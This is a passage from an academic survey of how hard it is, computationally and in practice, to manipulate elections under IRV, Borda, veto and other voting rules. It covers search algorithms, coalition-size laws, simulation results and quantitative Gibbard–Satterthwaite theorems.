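In each round, the algorithm finds the candidate who would be eliminated without the manipulator's vote. If one more vote wouldn't save that candidate, the candidate is eliminated and the count moves on. If it would, the search splits into two branches, one where the manipulator lets the candidate be eliminated and one where the manipulator saves the candidate and someone else is eliminated instead. In the second branch, the ballot has to stay with the saved candidate until that candidate is eliminated, so the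 manipulator has no choices to make before then.

In the 21-voter example, the search goes like this:

1. In the first round, *d* would go out, but one more vote would save *d* and eliminate *c*. The search splits.
2. If the manipulator lets *d* go, *c* has eight votes, *b* seven and *a* six. Now *a* would go out, but a vote for *a* would create a tie that eliminates *b*. The search splits again. If *a* goes out, *b* beats *c* by 13 to 8. If *b* goes out, *c* beats *a* by 15 to 7.
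3. If the manipulator saves *d* in the first round, *c* goes out. Then *a* has ten votes, *b* seven and *d* five. After *d* goes out too, *a* has 14 votes to *b*'s seven, and the manipulator's ballot can't change the result.

This voter can therefore elect *a*, *b* or *c*, but not *d*. The search covered nine situations, including the starting one, instead of 24 ballots.

The saving grows quickly with the number of candidates. Let *T*(*k*) be the largest number of situations the search may have to examine when *k* candidates remain and the ballot is free. A split leads to one situation with *k* − 1 candidates and a free ballot, and to another with *k* − 1 candidates and a committed ballot. The committed ballot can't become free before another candidate has gone out, which leaves at most *k* − 2. So

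*T*(*k*) ≤ 2 + *T*(*k* − 1) + *T*(*k* − 2).

Apart from the added 2, this is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, and it has the same growth rate, (1 + √5)/2 or about 1.62 per candidate. The running time is at most proportional to (*m* + *n*) × 1.62^*m* for *m* candidates and *n* voters. The exponential factor is below 123 for ten candidates and about 15,000 for 20. An ordinary computer can handle either, so even the worst-case running time doesn't protect elections of that size from manipulation.

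Conitzer and colleagues also constructed elections that force the search to grow at this rate. One candidate has one first-place vote, the next has two, the next three, and so on, with ties going to the candidate who started with fewer. A single vote can then postpone each elimination by one round. In large elections the gaps between candidates are usually much wider, so Conitzer and colleagues thought it unlikely that one voter could save a candidate from elimination even twice in a count. If the voter can never save anyone, the search never splits and takes no longer than counting the votes.

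### How hard the search is in practice

Walsh shortened the search by asking only whether one chosen candidate can win. His version abandons a branch as soon as that candidate is eliminated and stops as soon as it finds a way for the candidate to win. In the 21-voter example with *a* as the chosen candidate, it examines six situations instead of nine.

To compare the two versions, Walsh generated elections under impartial culture with equal numbers of candidates and other voters. The table gives the average number of situations examined and the average time on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4.

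| Candidates and voters | Original search | Time | Pruned search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59 | 0.03 s | 13 | 0.01 s |
| 32 | 570 | 0.63 s | 55 | 0.09 s |
| 64 | 14,676 | 33 s | 963 | 3 s |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 6,538 s | 159,221 | 177 s |

An election with 128 candidates therefore took about three minutes, although the worst-case bound for that many is above 10²⁶. These elections are also unusually hard to search because, with 128 voters and 128 candidates, each candidate has one first-place vote on average, so the early rounds are full of ties that a single vote can break.

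The times include elections in which the chosen candidate could not win. In those elections, the search can't end early with a lucky guess, because it has to rule out every possible ballot. A manipulator who learns that no preferred candidate can win knows that a sincere ballot is as good as any other.

In the main experiments, Walsh varied the numbers of candidates and voters separately, up to 128 of each, and tested 1,000 elections at each combination. The search was long only when both numbers were large, and then the manipulator had very little chance of changing the result. The chance of success declined smoothly as the number of voters rose. In many other NP-hard problems, by contrast, the chance that a solution exists drops suddenly from high to low, and the hardest instances occur at that drop.

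Walsh fitted a curve of the form *c* × *d*^*m* to the amount of searching, and found *d* = 1.008 under impartial culture. For votes from an urn model in which the second voter has a 50% chance of repeating the first voter's ranking, *d* was 1.001. The impartial culture rate can't hold for every size of electorate. With eight candidates, the recurrence allows at most 87 situations. Growing from 87 to the average of 159,221 found with 128 candidates and 128 voters requires an increase of at least 6% per candidate, compared with 0.8% in the fitted curve. But 6% is still far below the worst case of 62%.

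Results were similar for single-peaked votes and for elections that Walsh built from two sets of real ballots. In one set, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. In the other, ten members of a university hiring committee ranked three candidates. Both sets are tiny, and Walsh had to copy candidates to make the larger elections, so they provide limited evidence about real elections with 128 candidates. The results do show that the search stays short when many possible rankings never occur.

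Walsh also tested groups whose members all cast the same ballot, which the search can treat as one heavier ballot. With *n* other voters, a group of about √*n* could elect a randomly chosen candidate around half the time. Larger groups required less searching, and the hardest cases involved groups too small to have much chance. Walsh did not test groups whose members cast different ballots, which can sometimes achieve more.

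Bartholdi and colleagues had written that effective shortcuts would weaken the practical value of their idea, and such shortcuts did weaken it for a single IRV voter with full information. Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem still holds, but its proof relies on instances with many candidates and a series of near-ties. Later researchers also studied weighted votes, where manipulation can be NP-hard with only three candidates, and Walsh tested whether weighting made a difference in separate experiments on the veto rule.

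### What still deters a manipulator

Voters don't usually use a search algorithm to choose their ballots. De Panafieu and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Van der Straeten and colleagues as experimental evidence that the effort of working out a useful strategic IRV ballot can deter voters from trying. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) cites the same study for the view that this mental effort tends to encourage sincere voting. This difficulty has little to do with NP-hardness, since it can arise with four candidates. The protection is also fragile, because software could easily do the work for the voter.

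In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether chatbot-style AI models can manipulate an election. Each model receives the voting rule, its own preferences and every other ballot, and a program checks its answer against all possible ballots. The main design has 600 elections under five rules, including Borda and IRV. So far they have published only baselines, without results for any model.

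Software can't supply information about other voters, however, and manipulating IRV can require a lot of it. In the 21-voter example, voting for *d* helps only if *c* and *d* have exactly the same number of first places among the other voters. With one more voter who ranks *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *d* is eliminated first anyway and *c* wins, while with one more who ranks *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*, a sincere ballot already elects *a*. The manipulator also has to know which candidate will receive *c*'s ballots if *c* is eliminated, which a poll of first choices wouldn't reveal. Under Borda, the useful lie is to rank *c* last. A voter can guess that knowing only that *c* is *a*'s strongest rival, although the lie will change the result only in a close election.

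In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to manipulate eight voting rules. Each network acted as one voter in an election with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters, because a single ballot rarely changes the result in a group larger than a committee.

A network received numbers showing how much its voter liked each candidate, plus one of six kinds of information about the sincere votes:

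- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the margin of every head-to-head contest
- the order of those margins by size
- only the winner of each head-to-head contest
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely

The network then chose one of the possible rankings (720 with six candidates). It had learned from elections in which the best ballots were marked. Holliday and colleagues scored it by how much its ballot improved the result for the voter over a sincere ballot, divided by the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. If a voter values the best candidate at 0.9 and the worst at 0.1, a ballot that replaces a winner worth 0.3 with one worth 0.5 scores 0.2/0.8, or 25%. A ballot that makes the result worse gets a negative score. For comparison, they calculated the average score of an ideal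 manipulator who knows every ballot and always casts the best ballot in response.

Borda was easy to exploit. Large enough networks could gain by manipulating it when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest, and they gained more when given the margins. IRV was quite resistant to networks with limited information, even though the ideal manipulator gained more against it than against some of the other rules. The two rules therefore differ more for a voter with partial information than the ideal manipulator's results suggest.

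Networks given only the sincere winners still gained 30–40% as much as the ideal manipulator against IRV. With the same information, networks gained almost nothing or lost against maximin and Split Cycle, a rule that resolves majority cycles by ignoring the narrowest majority in each. Those two rules were the least manipulable overall. When voters and candidates were random points on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating either rule.

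These results hardly match the NP-hardness theorems. Maximin is one of the two most resistant rules, yet the greedy method manipulates it perfectly when it has full information. Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate, yet networks learned to gain by manipulating it under two of the three vote models. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because with at most six candidates a computer can try every ballot. But the mismatch means that a committee worried about strategic voting would learn little from checking which rules are NP-hard to manipulate.

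A voter's ability to manipulate an election also depends on the type of information they have. Opinion polls usually report something like first-place counts. With six candidates, networks given only those counts did not learn to profitably manipulate any rule except plurality and perhaps, by a small amount, Borda. This is encouraging for committees, but more training or a different kind of network might have found a profitable strategy.

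None of the six kinds of information included the order in which IRV would eliminate the candidates or where each candidate's ballots would go next. The manipulator in the 21-voter example needed both facts. Committee members who know their colleagues well may have a good idea of both, and a search like Walsh's would then take them a fraction of a second.

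## Coalitions with weighted votes under the veto and Borda rules

When there are few candidates, one manipulator can try every ranking. A group whose ballots count equally can also try all its options, because only the number of members casting each ballot matters. Suppose 20 voters want one of three candidates to win under the veto rule. They only have to decide how many will veto each of the other two, which leaves 21 options. If their votes have different weights, who vetoes whom also matters, and the number of options rises to 2²⁰, or about a million.

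Shareholder meetings and the US Electoral College use weighted votes. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved that with weights, manipulation by a coalition is NP-hard under most common rules once there are three or four candidates. As Faliszewski and Procaccia recount, Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra later settled the question for all rules based on points. The problem is easy if every place below first earns the same number of points, and NP-hard otherwise. It is easy under plurality because every member should vote for the coalition's favourite. The veto rule with three candidates in effect gives 1, 1 and 0 points, so the problem is NP-hard.

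### Veto manipulation as number partitioning

Suppose a coalition wants *a* to win against *b* and *c*, and *a* wins any tie. The other voters, whose weights total 8, have already vetoed *a*. The coalition's four members have weights 3, 5, 1 and 7.

For *a* to win, *b* and *c* must each end up with vetoes weighing at least 8. The coalition's total weight is exactly 16, so it must split into two groups of equal weight, which it can do because 3 + 5 = 1 + 7. Of the 16 ways to assign four members to two targets, only this split and the same split with the targets swapped work. Finding such a split is an instance of the NP-hard problem PARTITION.

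Other three-candidate veto elections lead to a slightly looser version of the problem. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the weights of the outsiders' vetoes against *a*, *b* and *c*, and let *S* be the coalition's total weight. After the coalition votes, *b* and *c* have vetoes weighing *B* + *C* + *S* between them. If their totals differ by Δ, the smaller one is (*B* + *C* + *S* − Δ)/2. This has to be at least *A*, so the coalition needs a split with

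Δ ≤ *B* + *C* + *S* − 2*A*.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0, so only a perfect split will do.

Walsh could therefore look for manipulations with a standard partitioning algorithm by Richard Korf. It puts the two largest numbers on opposite sides, replaces them with their difference and repeats this until one number is left, which is the difference between the two groups' totals. The list 7, 5, 3, 1 becomes 3, 2, 1, then 1, 1, then 0, which gives the split above. If the final difference is too large, the algorithm goes back and tries putting two numbers on the same side. For example, its first attempt on 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 ends with a difference of 2, so it has to go back to find the even split, 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. The number of branches it explores measures how hard the election is to manipulate.

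### The square-root law

Whether a coalition faces a hard problem depends partly on its size. A tiny coalition usually can't change the result, and a very large one can do so without careful planning.

Suppose 10,000 outsiders with equal votes each veto one of three candidates at random. Each veto raises the difference between *a*'s and *b*'s totals by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability. The variance per vote is 2/3, so with *n* outsiders the difference has a standard deviation of √(2*n*/3), or about 82 here. A coalition of ten can change the difference by at most 10, and the two totals end up within 10 of each other only about 10% of the time. With a million outsiders, this falls to about 1%.

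A coalition of 1,000, again with 10,000 outsiders, will almost always have enough vetoes to make its favourite win. If the favourite has the most vetoes, the coalition has to make up the deficit against both rivals, 2*A* − *B* − *C*. This quantity has a standard deviation of √(2*n*), or about 141, and the coalition has about seven times that many vetoes. The boundary between weak and powerful coalitions therefore lies at some multiple of √*n*, where √*n* is 100 here.

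Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a bound for small coalitions that applies to all rules based on points, with a fixed number of candidates. The bound requires only the mild assumptions that the outsiders vote independently and that each voter's ballot has some randomness in how it separates any two candidates. The probability that a coalition of *k* voters can change the result is then at most of order *k*/√*n*.

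The result for large coalitions also requires that all outsiders draw their votes from the same distribution. If two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score, a coalition whose size *k* is much larger than √*n* can almost always elect whichever of them it likes. The probability of failure shrinks like e^(−*dk*²/*n*) for some constant *d*. The coalition's members can simply all rank that candidate first and take turns ranking each of the others last.

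But if one candidate has the highest expected score, the same theorem gives the opposite result. Suppose each outsider vetoes *a* with probability 30% and *b* and *c* with probability 35% each. With 10,000 outsiders, *a* receives about 500 fewer vetoes than either rival, and with a million, about 50,000 fewer. Almost no coalition of size near √*n* can overcome that lead, and the size needed is a fixed share of the electorate. In Alaska's 2022 special election, √*n* was about 434, but electing Begich would have taken a coalition of 2,582 Palin supporters. So the law describes how power grows with size in evenly balanced electorates, and it overstates the power of small coalitions in most political elections.

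A coalition also needs to be larger when other voters move in blocs. If the 10,000 voters outside the coalition voted in 100 equal blocs, the standard deviation of the difference between two candidates' scores would be 816 instead of 82, and the coalition would have to be ten times larger to have the same influence.

### Almost every common rule

Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability*, extended the law far beyond rules based on points. A generalized scoring rule turns each ballot into a list of numbers, adds the lists together, and picks the winner based only on how the totals rank by size.

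IRV fits this description. For every set of candidates who might remain in some round, a ballot gives one point to the member of that set it ranks highest. With three candidates, there are nine totals, three for the full set and two for each pair. When exactly the candidates in a set remain, the one with the lowest total in that set is eliminated, so the order of the totals determines the whole count. Copeland's rule and maximin also belong to the class, which Xia and Conitzer characterised by two axioms in *Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules*. Dodgson's rule does not belong to it. That rule elects the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on ballots.

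Under the veto and Borda rules, if the coalition's size grows no faster than *n*^*p*, where *n* is the number of voters and *p* is below 1/2, the chance that it can manipulate a random profile is at most of order *n*^(*p* − 1/2). With *p* = 1/4, for example, the coalition has about 10 members among 10,000 voters and 100 among 100 million, and the bound is ten times smaller in the second case. If *p* is between 1/2 and 1 and the votes are uniformly random, a simple greedy procedure almost always finds a manipulation.

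The square root appears in related results too. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) cites a proof by Pritchard and Slinko that the expected margin of victory under impartial culture is of order √*n* for every points-based rule. Smoothed-analysis results on insincere voting have the same limit.

### Coalitions of about the critical size

These theorems leave open the case where the coalition's size *k* is close to a fixed multiple of √*n*. Coalitions much smaller than √*n* can't change the result, so they have nothing to compute, and much larger ones can follow a trivial plan. If manipulation is ever hard on typical profiles, it should be for coalitions of this intermediate size. Procaccia and Rosenschein thought so too, at least for rules based on points.

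Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of size *c*√*n*. They assumed that votes are drawn independently from one distribution that gives every ranking some probability, and that every candidate has a real chance of winning. For generalized scoring rules and every positive *c*, the probability that the coalition can elect anyone it likes approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 as *n* grows, and this limit changes smoothly with *c*.

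Mossel and colleagues take their result as a sign that manipulation is tractable even at the critical size, because gradual transitions like this one often accompany easy problems, and sudden ones hard problems. This evidence is not conclusive, since no theorem rules out a hard problem with a gradual transition.

They also give an explicit coalition size that is large enough for any rule that treats voters equally. For three candidates under impartial culture, their formula guarantees a 90% chance that the coalition can elect any candidate when *c* is about 386. A coalition of that size would be larger than the whole electorate unless there were at least about 149,000 voters. Because the guarantee has to cover every such rule, it is another worst-case bound, and it greatly overstates the size a coalition needs under the veto rule.

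### Walsh's veto experiments

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, simulated veto elections with three candidates and between 36 and 196 outsiders. Each outsider vetoed a random candidate, with a random weight of up to 256. Walsh ran 10,000 elections for each setting and asked whether a coalition of *k* could elect a chosen candidate. When he plotted the results against *k*/√*n*, all sizes of electorate followed roughly the same curve,

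1 − (2/3)e^(−*k*/√*n*).

With no coalition, the chosen candidate wins a third of the time. With 100 voters outside the coalition, the curve gives that candidate a 60% chance of winning for a coalition of five, 75% for ten and 91% for twenty. The curve barely changed when Walsh increased the maximum weight to 65,536 or drew the weights from a normal distribution. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports a similarly gradual rise for IRV.

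The formula is a fit to data, and it can't be exact for large coalitions. Under the formula, the chance of failure shrinks like e^(−*k*/√*n*), whereas Procaccia and Rosenschein's bound shrinks like e^(−*dk*²/*n*), which is eventually much smaller. The difference is small over the range that Walsh tested.

To measure difficulty, Walsh gave the weights about as many binary digits as the coalition had members, which usually makes number partitioning hardest. Even so, Korf's algorithm solved most elections in a single branch. This was also true at the critical coalition size, where only some elections were manipulable.

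### Why hard veto elections are rare

Walsh explains this with three cases. If the coalition's favourite *a* has no more vetoes than either rival, *a* wins whichever rivals the coalition vetoes. If only one rival has fewer vetoes than *a*, the whole coalition should veto that rival, and *a* wins if the coalition has enough weight. The coalition has to decide how to split its vetoes only if *a* has more vetoes than both rivals.

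In that third case, the coalition needs a total weight *S* of at least *D* = 2*A* − *B* − *C* to make up both deficits. No split works if *S* is less than *D*, and nearly any sensible split works if *S* is well above *D*. The election is hard only if the spare weight *S* − *D* is about as small as the imbalance in the best possible split, because the coalition then has to find a nearly perfect split.

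The best split of *k* random weights up to *w* is extremely even, because there are so many splits to choose from. Its imbalance is at most of order *w*√*k*/2^*k*. But *D* varies between elections by about *w*√*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough probability that *D* falls in the dangerous range, and the weights cancel out:

√*k*/(2^*k* √*n*).

At the critical size, √*n* is about *k*, so this is about 1/(√*k* · 2^*k*). For a coalition of 20 facing 400 outsiders, that is one in five million, to within a constant factor. Checking all 2^*k* splits in each of these elections would add almost nothing to the average running time.

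The cancellation depends on the weights having enough digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, *S* and *D* balance exactly much more often, but there are then many perfect splits, and the record-keeping method for PARTITION finds one quickly.

Walsh stresses that this is a heuristic argument, not a proof. It treats the totals as normally distributed and assumes that the outsiders vote independently. It also assumes that hard elections occur only when the spare weight is within that narrow range. Experiments support this last assumption, but no one has proved it.

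### Perfectly balanced elections

Hard cases can therefore be found where the coalition has no spare weight. Walsh constructed such cases, called "hung" elections, in which every outsider vetoes the coalition's favourite and the coalition has exactly twice the outsiders' weight, so it needs a perfect split. The example with weights 3, 5, 1 and 7 is one of these elections.

These elections did become hard. With coalitions of 6 to 24 members, the chance of success fell sharply when the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members, and the search grew rapidly around the same point. For 24 members, the weights at that point go up to about 17 million. A computer could still check all 8.4 million splits, but checking every split would be hopeless for 100 members.

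Walsh then let one outsider veto a random candidate. If the outsider's weight was similar to that of each coalition member, manipulation became easy again. Adding an outsider with weight 4 to the example shows why. If the outsider vetoes *a*, the coalition can't win, because it would need a veto weight of 24 and has only 16. If the outsider vetoes *b*, the coalition needs 4 against *b* and 8 against *c*, which leaves 4 to spare. Six of the 16 assignments now work, instead of two. A veto against *c* has the same effect.

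Real shareholder meetings may have large blocs that vote together, which violates the assumption of independent votes. But correlation alone doesn't make a veto election hard. The weights must also balance almost exactly, and a coalition facing such a balance could break it by recruiting one more shareholder of ordinary size.

### Two manipulators under Borda

Borda is easy for a single manipulator to manipulate, as the greedy method from 1989 shows. With two manipulators, manipulation is NP-hard even if all votes have equal weight. Two teams independently settled this well-known open question in 2011. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) gives one of the proofs and compares it with the other, by Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger.

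Both proofs start from a puzzle about sums. Given *q* target numbers that add up to *q*(*q* + 1), can one write the numbers from 1 to *q* in two orders so that adding the two lists place by place gives the targets? For the targets 3, 4, 5, the lists 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work. In the election, each list holds the points that one manipulator gives to the rivals, and each target is the most that a rival can receive without overtaking the favourite. The hard elections are again perfectly balanced, because the targets add up to exactly the points that the two ballots must give these rivals, so every rival has to reach its limit.

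As with IRV, the problem is hard only if the number of candidates can grow without limit. The number of voters hardly matters, since Betzler and colleagues' construction uses only three voters outside the coalition.

### Greedy ballots need at most one extra voter

In *Algorithms for the Coalitional Manipulation Problem*, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) had already avoided most of this difficulty with a greedy method that fills in the coalition's ballots one at a time. Each ballot ranks the coalition's favourite first and the other candidates in reverse order of their current scores, so the strongest rival comes last.

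Davies and colleagues give an example in which this isn't quite good enough. Two voters outside the coalition rank the candidates *d*, *b*, *c*, *a* and *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. The coalition wants *a* to win, and ties go to *a*.

| Ballots counted | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outsiders | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| plus greedy ballot *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| plus greedy ballot *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
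| plus greedy ballot *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two outsiders plus *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* and *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The greedy method needs three manipulators, but two are enough if they coordinate better. With two, the three rivals share 18 points and none may have more than 6, so each must finish with exactly 6.

Zuckerman and colleagues proved that the greedy method needs at most one extra voter under Borda. If the coalition's members have different weights, the extra voter must be as heavy as the heaviest member. They considered a group of strong rivals whom the greedy ballots always put in the bottom places. No other ballots could give this group a lower average score, so if *k* manipulators can succeed, the favourite can at least match that average. The difficult part is showing that the greedy ballots keep the group's scores so close together that one more ballot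 lifts the favourite above all of them.

Unlike most of the evidence against NP-hardness as a protection, this result doesn't depend on any model of how people vote. It is a worst-case theorem that holds on every profile, and it limits the practical importance of the worst-case hardness result. The greedy method can fail only if the coalition is the smallest that could succeed. The guarantee for maximin is weaker, and the coalition may need to double in size.

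*New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation* reaches a similar conclusion without adding voters. If *k* manipulators can elect their favourite among *m* candidates by a margin of order *k*√(*m* log *m*), an efficient randomised method will very probably find votes that elect that candidate.

### How often simple methods find the smallest coalition

Davies and colleagues tried to remove even the one-voter error. They treated a coalition's points as objects to pack into boxes, one for each rival. Each box holds as many points as that rival can receive without overtaking the favourite. They proved that one can always rearrange the packed points into valid ballots with the same totals, so a method can place the points in any order without checking that they form valid ballots.

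Largest Fit gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the most room. Average Fit picks the rival with the most room per score it has yet to receive, and gives it the largest remaining score that fits. The table shows how often each method found the smallest possible coalition in elections with 4 to 128 candidates.

| Method | Impartial culture | Urn model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 74.9% | 76.3% |
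| Largest Fit | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The greedy method's success rate under impartial culture fell from 94% with four candidates to 65% with 128, while Average Fit's fell only from 100% to 98%. But even with 128 candidates, both methods found coalitions that were close to the smallest possible size on average. The smallest coalition had 9.29 members on average, compared with 9.63 for the greedy method and 9.31 for Average Fit.

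These percentages exclude elections where an exact solver couldn't find the smallest coalition within an hour, and those may be the hardest ones. Only 177 of 32,679 elections were excluded under impartial culture, and one in the urn model. Even if Average Fit had failed on all 177, its success rate under impartial culture would still have been about 98%.

The same methods perform worse against Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates by Borda score. With five candidates and five outsiders under impartial culture, Average Fit found the smallest coalition in 76% of elections under Baldwin's rule and 78% under Nanson's, compared with 99.8% under Borda. Davies and colleagues also showed that the greedy method's guarantee does not carry over, by constructing elections in which the number of extra voters it needs grows without limit.

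The researchers conclude that rules which eliminate candidates in rounds are harder to manipulate in practice. That may be true of large elections, but the experiments only show that these particular shortcuts do worse on these rules, and a better shortcut may exist. In the five-candidate elections, the researchers found the smallest coalitions by brute force, and manipulators on a committee could do the same.

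## The search for a rule that is hard to manipulate on most profiles

Each of these shortcuts works on particular rules, so someone might still invent a rule on which every shortcut usually fails. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm gave a general argument against this in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*. They note that no rule can be hard to manipulate in every election, because a manipulator could keep a list of elections with known solutions. But a designer could still hope for a rule that is hard to manipulate in, say, 99% of the elections where manipulation is possible.

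A silly rule can be hard to manipulate on most profiles. For example, it could count a ballot only if part of the ballot encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. To exclude such rules, any useful impossibility result has to assume that ballots simply express support for candidates.

### When only two candidates can win

Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm works for any rule that a computer can run quickly. It gives the manipulators arbitrary ballots and runs the rule to find the winner, *w*. Then, for each other candidate in turn, it has every manipulator rank that candidate first and *w* last, and runs the rule again. It stops as soon as someone other than *w* wins. With *m* candidates, it runs the rule at most *m* times.

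In the 209-voter Borda election, suppose one L supporter is the manipulator and ties go to L. The other 208 ballots give B 306 points, L 304 and U 14. If the algorithm starts with the sincere ballot L, B, U, then B wins by 307 to 306. It might next try U, L, B, and B still wins, by 306 to 305. Then it tries L, U, B, and L wins because L and B tie at 306.

The algorithm finds every candidate whom the manipulators can elect if the election meets two conditions:

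- Weak monotonicity: if the manipulators can elect *c* at all, then *w* loses when they all rank *c* first and *w* last. This must hold for every pair of candidates *c* and *w*.
- Exactly two candidates can win, depending on how the manipulators vote.

To prove this, suppose the two possible winners are *w* and *c*. If the algorithm tries *c*, weak monotonicity means that *w* loses, so *c* must win. If it stops before trying *c*, it has found a winner other than *w*, which must be *c*.

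Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can do the same for three possible winners, because such an algorithm would solve the weighted veto problem with three candidates. So a rule can be hard to manipulate in most manipulable elections only if many of those elections violate one of the two conditions.

Weak monotonicity is a mild requirement that even IRV usually meets. The other condition is more doubtful. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that candidates' scores tend to spread out as the electorate grows. It would then be a coincidence for the top two to be close enough for a few manipulators to change the winner, and a further coincidence for a third candidate to be that close too. Under plurality with *n* random votes, the top two are within one vote of each other with probability of order 1/√*n*, and the top three with probability of order 1/*n*.

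They checked this with 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting, using what is in effect the Mallows model. With three candidates, one manipulator and φ = 2/3, the share of elections that met both conditions approached 100% for every rule they tested as the number of other voters grew to 400. Under impartial culture, the share approached 100% or at least exceeded 70%. With five candidates and φ = 2/3, it approached 100% for every rule except IRV. These figures are lower bounds, and the one for IRV is especially conservative because they counted an election as having more than two possible winners whenever the manipulators could change who is eliminated in two rounds, even if the winner stayed the same.

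But a single manipulator with three candidates has only six possible ballots and could try them all. The simulations therefore support the two-winner condition mostly in cases where manipulation was already easy. For elections with many candidates or large coalitions, support for the condition comes from the argument about scores spreading out.

Conitzer and Sandholm also looked for ways around their result. One is to pick two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. No voter can manipulate this, but with ten candidates a Condorcet winner would win only 20% of the time. Another is to keep an ordinary rule and banish every voter who could have changed the result, so that the winner no longer matters to them. This would sometimes banish more than half the electorate. A rule whose winner is hard to compute doesn't help much either, since manipulators could use any program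 fast enough for the election officials.

### Counting manipulable profiles for every rule

Another line of research concerns how many profiles a single voter can manipulate. It assumes impartial culture but almost nothing about the rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one such profile exists, and some rules come close to that minimum. For example, a rule that follows one voter on nearly every profile may have very few manipulable profiles.

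The theorems therefore depend on a distance ε, the smallest share of profiles on which the winner must change to turn the rule into an exception to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The exceptions are rules that depend on only one voter or allow at most two winners. For plurality with four candidates and many voters, ε is about 1/2. Each candidate wins on about a quarter of the profiles, so changing the winner on about half of them is enough to leave only two possible winners.

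Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan published the first theorem of this kind in 2008, for three candidates. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) gives the full version. If a neutral rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of profiles, a random voter who switches to a random ballot in a random profile gains with probability at least *C*ε²/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *C* is a fixed positive constant.

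The proof uses Arrow's theorem. If random insincere ballots almost never helped the voters who cast them, the choice between *a* and *b* would depend very little on where voters ranked *c*. One could then use the rule to construct head-to-head contests that almost never form a cycle, with each contest depending only on how voters rank its two candidates. Kalai had already proved that the outcomes of neutral contests of this kind must nearly always match or reverse one voter's preferences.

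With three candidates, this result has no bearing on computational difficulty, because a voter can try all six rankings. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended it to neutral rules with four or more candidates. They treated profiles as points, joined any two that differ in one ballot, and coloured each point by its winner. They proved that regions of three colours meet in many places, and the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a manipulable profile near each one.

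Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the remaining condition, neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all candidates equally. This matters because a rule that treats voters equally often has to favour some candidates when it breaks ties. Real elections can also be non-neutral because someone on the ballot is ineligible, as in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate in which a dead man received 828 votes.

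The table gives the guaranteed minimums for *n* voters and *m* candidates.

| Theorem | Rules covered | Share of profiles that are manipulable | Chance that a random attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Neutral, *m* = 3 | *C*ε²/*n* | *C*ε²/*n* |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral, *m* ≥ 4 | ε²/(10⁴*n*³*m*³⁰) | ε²/(10⁹*n*⁴*m*³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | All, *m* ≥ 3 | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*m*¹⁶⁶) | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹*n*⁶⁸*m*¹⁶⁷) |

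In the last two rows, a random attempt means choosing a voter at random and shuffling four neighbouring candidates on that voter's ballot. Isaksson and colleagues also have a bound for completely random ballots, but it shrinks much faster as *m* grows because its denominator contains the cube of *m*!.

### A random ballot as an algorithm

These theorems also suggest a way to manipulate. Even without understanding the rule, a voter who knows the other ballots can make a random change to their own, run the rule on a computer, and repeat until the result improves. If a random change works one time in 1,000 in this election, the voter needs 1,000 tries on average.

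But the guaranteed chance of success, δ, is an average over profiles and voters. The chance must therefore be at least δ/2 for at least a share δ/2 of all pairs of a profile and a voter, and about 2/δ tries are enough for those pairs. The theorems don't establish whether manipulation is easy for the other pairs, and Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only a few voters can manipulate efficiently.

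Faliszewski and Procaccia wrote that, if one accepts impartial culture, the theorem for four or more candidates settles that no rule is usually hard to manipulate. That seems too strong, because a rule could make manipulation hard in 99% of manipulable profiles and still satisfy all these bounds, as long as the other 1% contained enough easy cases. Isaksson and colleagues themselves concluded more carefully that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

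### What "often" means with a million voters

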